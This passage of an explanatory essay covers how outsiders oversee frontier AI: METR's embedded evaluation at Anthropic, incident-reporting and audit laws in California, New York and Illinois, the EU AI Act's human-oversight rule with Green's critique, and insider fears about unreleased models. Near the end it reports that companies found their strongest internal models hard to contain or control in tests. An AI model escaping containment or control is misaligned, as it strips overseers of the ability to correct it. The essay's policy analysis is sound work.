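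The best answer may be to publish the evidence, as Cotra (2026) recommends in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra, who works on METR's investigations but wrote in a personal capacity, argues that outside scientists should have to trust only that evaluators aren't lying, and should be able to judge for themselves what the evidence means. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can tell whether the investigation was careful or overly friendly. Cotra concedes that companies' trade secrets will always limit what can be published. The redactions in November were a severe case, and METR could follow her advice only in part.

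A company could also let a second team study the same redacted evidence without working in its offices. If the two teams disagreed mostly in one direction, that would suggest working alongside the staff had influenced the first team. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them and keep them independent.

### What the law puts before officials

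American state laws mostly give officials more documents from developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier AI, the most advanced general models, to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for incident reports and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026).

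A short deadline helps only if the developer knows that something has happened. Anthropic took about seven months to find the fourth security incident, and a deadline of 72 hours or 15 days would not have made it search more widely. Whether that incident was serious enough for either law to apply is a separate question. These laws also deal with catastrophes. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. An official who wants to know how often a customer-service agent sends refunds to the wrong passenger will not find out through either law.

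Requiring companies to publish a framework may also give them a reason to promise less. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic whose complaints Mowshowitz reprints, objects that alongside its own safety policy the company wrote a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding commitments about models used only inside the company. Amodei defends this as necessary for flexibility. The omission matters because the strongest models may never reach the public. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August that staff were making heavy use of a system called Model 2, which it had no plans to release. California does require large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the developers write those summaries themselves.

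Illinois's SB 315 resembles the other two laws and takes effect at the start of 2027, but from 2028 it will also require an independent audit of each large frontier developer every year. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require such audits. Illinois officials should then have at least one document about each developer that the developer didn't write.

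How much that document reveals will depend on what the auditor can test. Cotra worries that talk of auditing is premature, because companies' claims about safety are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. An auditor could confirm that a company held every meeting its framework calls for without learning whether its monitoring works. Yearly audits also lag behind the release of new models, so they are better suited to checking a company's procedures than to vouching for any one system. Checking procedures is still useful, because a developer that had to show an auditor how it chose which records to search might have noticed the missing ones sooner.

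The six METR employees can see things that none of these laws entitles an official to see, but they are there because Anthropic invited them. Companies won't be able to cancel the Illinois audits, because the law requires them, but the auditors may well see less than the METR employees do.

### Human oversight under Article 14

European law takes a different approach, meant to put a capable person next to the system. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias.

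Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers have postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

Naming automation bias in a law is sensible, but awareness of the bias does little to prevent it. The doctors in Pakistan had taken a course in AI, but it did not fully protect them from flawed advice. If the airline used AI to screen cabin crew applicants, its recruiters could know about automation bias and still lack the time or information to tell which rejections were wrong.

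In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, compared 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms with research on how people perform in that role. He concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies make matters worse by lending legitimacy to faulty or controversial algorithms. An agency can tell critics that a person makes the final decision, and when something goes wrong, the blame tends to fall on that person instead of on the officials who bought the system.

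This could mislead even a distant decision-maker who knows the AI's exact error rate, if they overestimate the people checking its work. Suppose an official knows that a screening system wrongly rejects 10 of every 100 good applicants, and considers that unacceptable. The vendor promises that trained recruiters will review every rejection. The official assumes they will catch 95 percent of the mistakes, leaving one good applicant in 200 wrongly rejected, and approves the system. If the recruiters catch only 41 percent, like the managers in Wiles and colleagues' experiment, about six in 100 will still be wrongly rejected, roughly twelve times as many as the official expected.

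Green wants to shift the burden of proof to the institution, which would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, before the public or its representatives approve it. This could delay useful systems. A reviewer who catches 41 percent of errors is better than none if the system would go into use anyway, but if officials approve it only because of the reviewer, the reviewer may do more harm than good.

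Much of Green's evidence comes from older tools, such as scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, which give the person checking them little more than a number. Modern agents can explain their work and link to records, which could make checking easier, but fluent explanations can also persuade people of wrong answers. Article 14 allows for Green's remedy because it requires oversight to be effective. A regulator could require a company to plant mistakes and measure how many its overseers catch. A regulator that accepts training certificates and a stop button as proof would be making the assumption Green criticises.

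### Doubts inside the companies

Axios reported on 24 November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees of both companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. Both companies reportedly have models far more powerful than their public ones, and have found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. Employees are also debating whether future models should stay inside the companies.

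OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and said the company may slow down or hold back. Neither reply settles whether the employees are right, though Anthropic's reply supports the idea that officials should know about unreleased models.

If the report is accurate, the people closest to these systems trust them less than anyone could from outside. Similar claims had appeared before. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and wrote that many executives and senior researchers privately expressed fears that they toned down for the press. Evan Hubinger, who leads work on alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Another researcher told Fortune (2026) that "the more senior the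 employee, the more concerned they are". That would be the reverse of NASA in 1986, where management gave the lowest estimate of risk. But senior people at an AI company often know its models well, so their rank doesn't put them as far from the work as the airline's executive.

All this is unsettled. "Many employees" could mean thirty people or a thousand, and those who talk to journalists are probably more worried than their colleagues. People who fear AI may also seek out jobs at these companies, so employees' opinions may reflect who applies as much as what they see there. Outsiders haven't seen the unreleased models, so the two groups are not judging the same system. Cynics suspect that such warnings advertise how powerful the products are, which Coxon denies. Employees who own shares have a reason to keep quiet about a model that can't be sold, which makes the doubts they do voice somewhat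 more credible.

METR and the worried employees could both be right. METR agreed that the risk was low for the models Anthropic had in July, mainly because their capabilities were limited. The employees' fears could still prove correct for a much stronger model.
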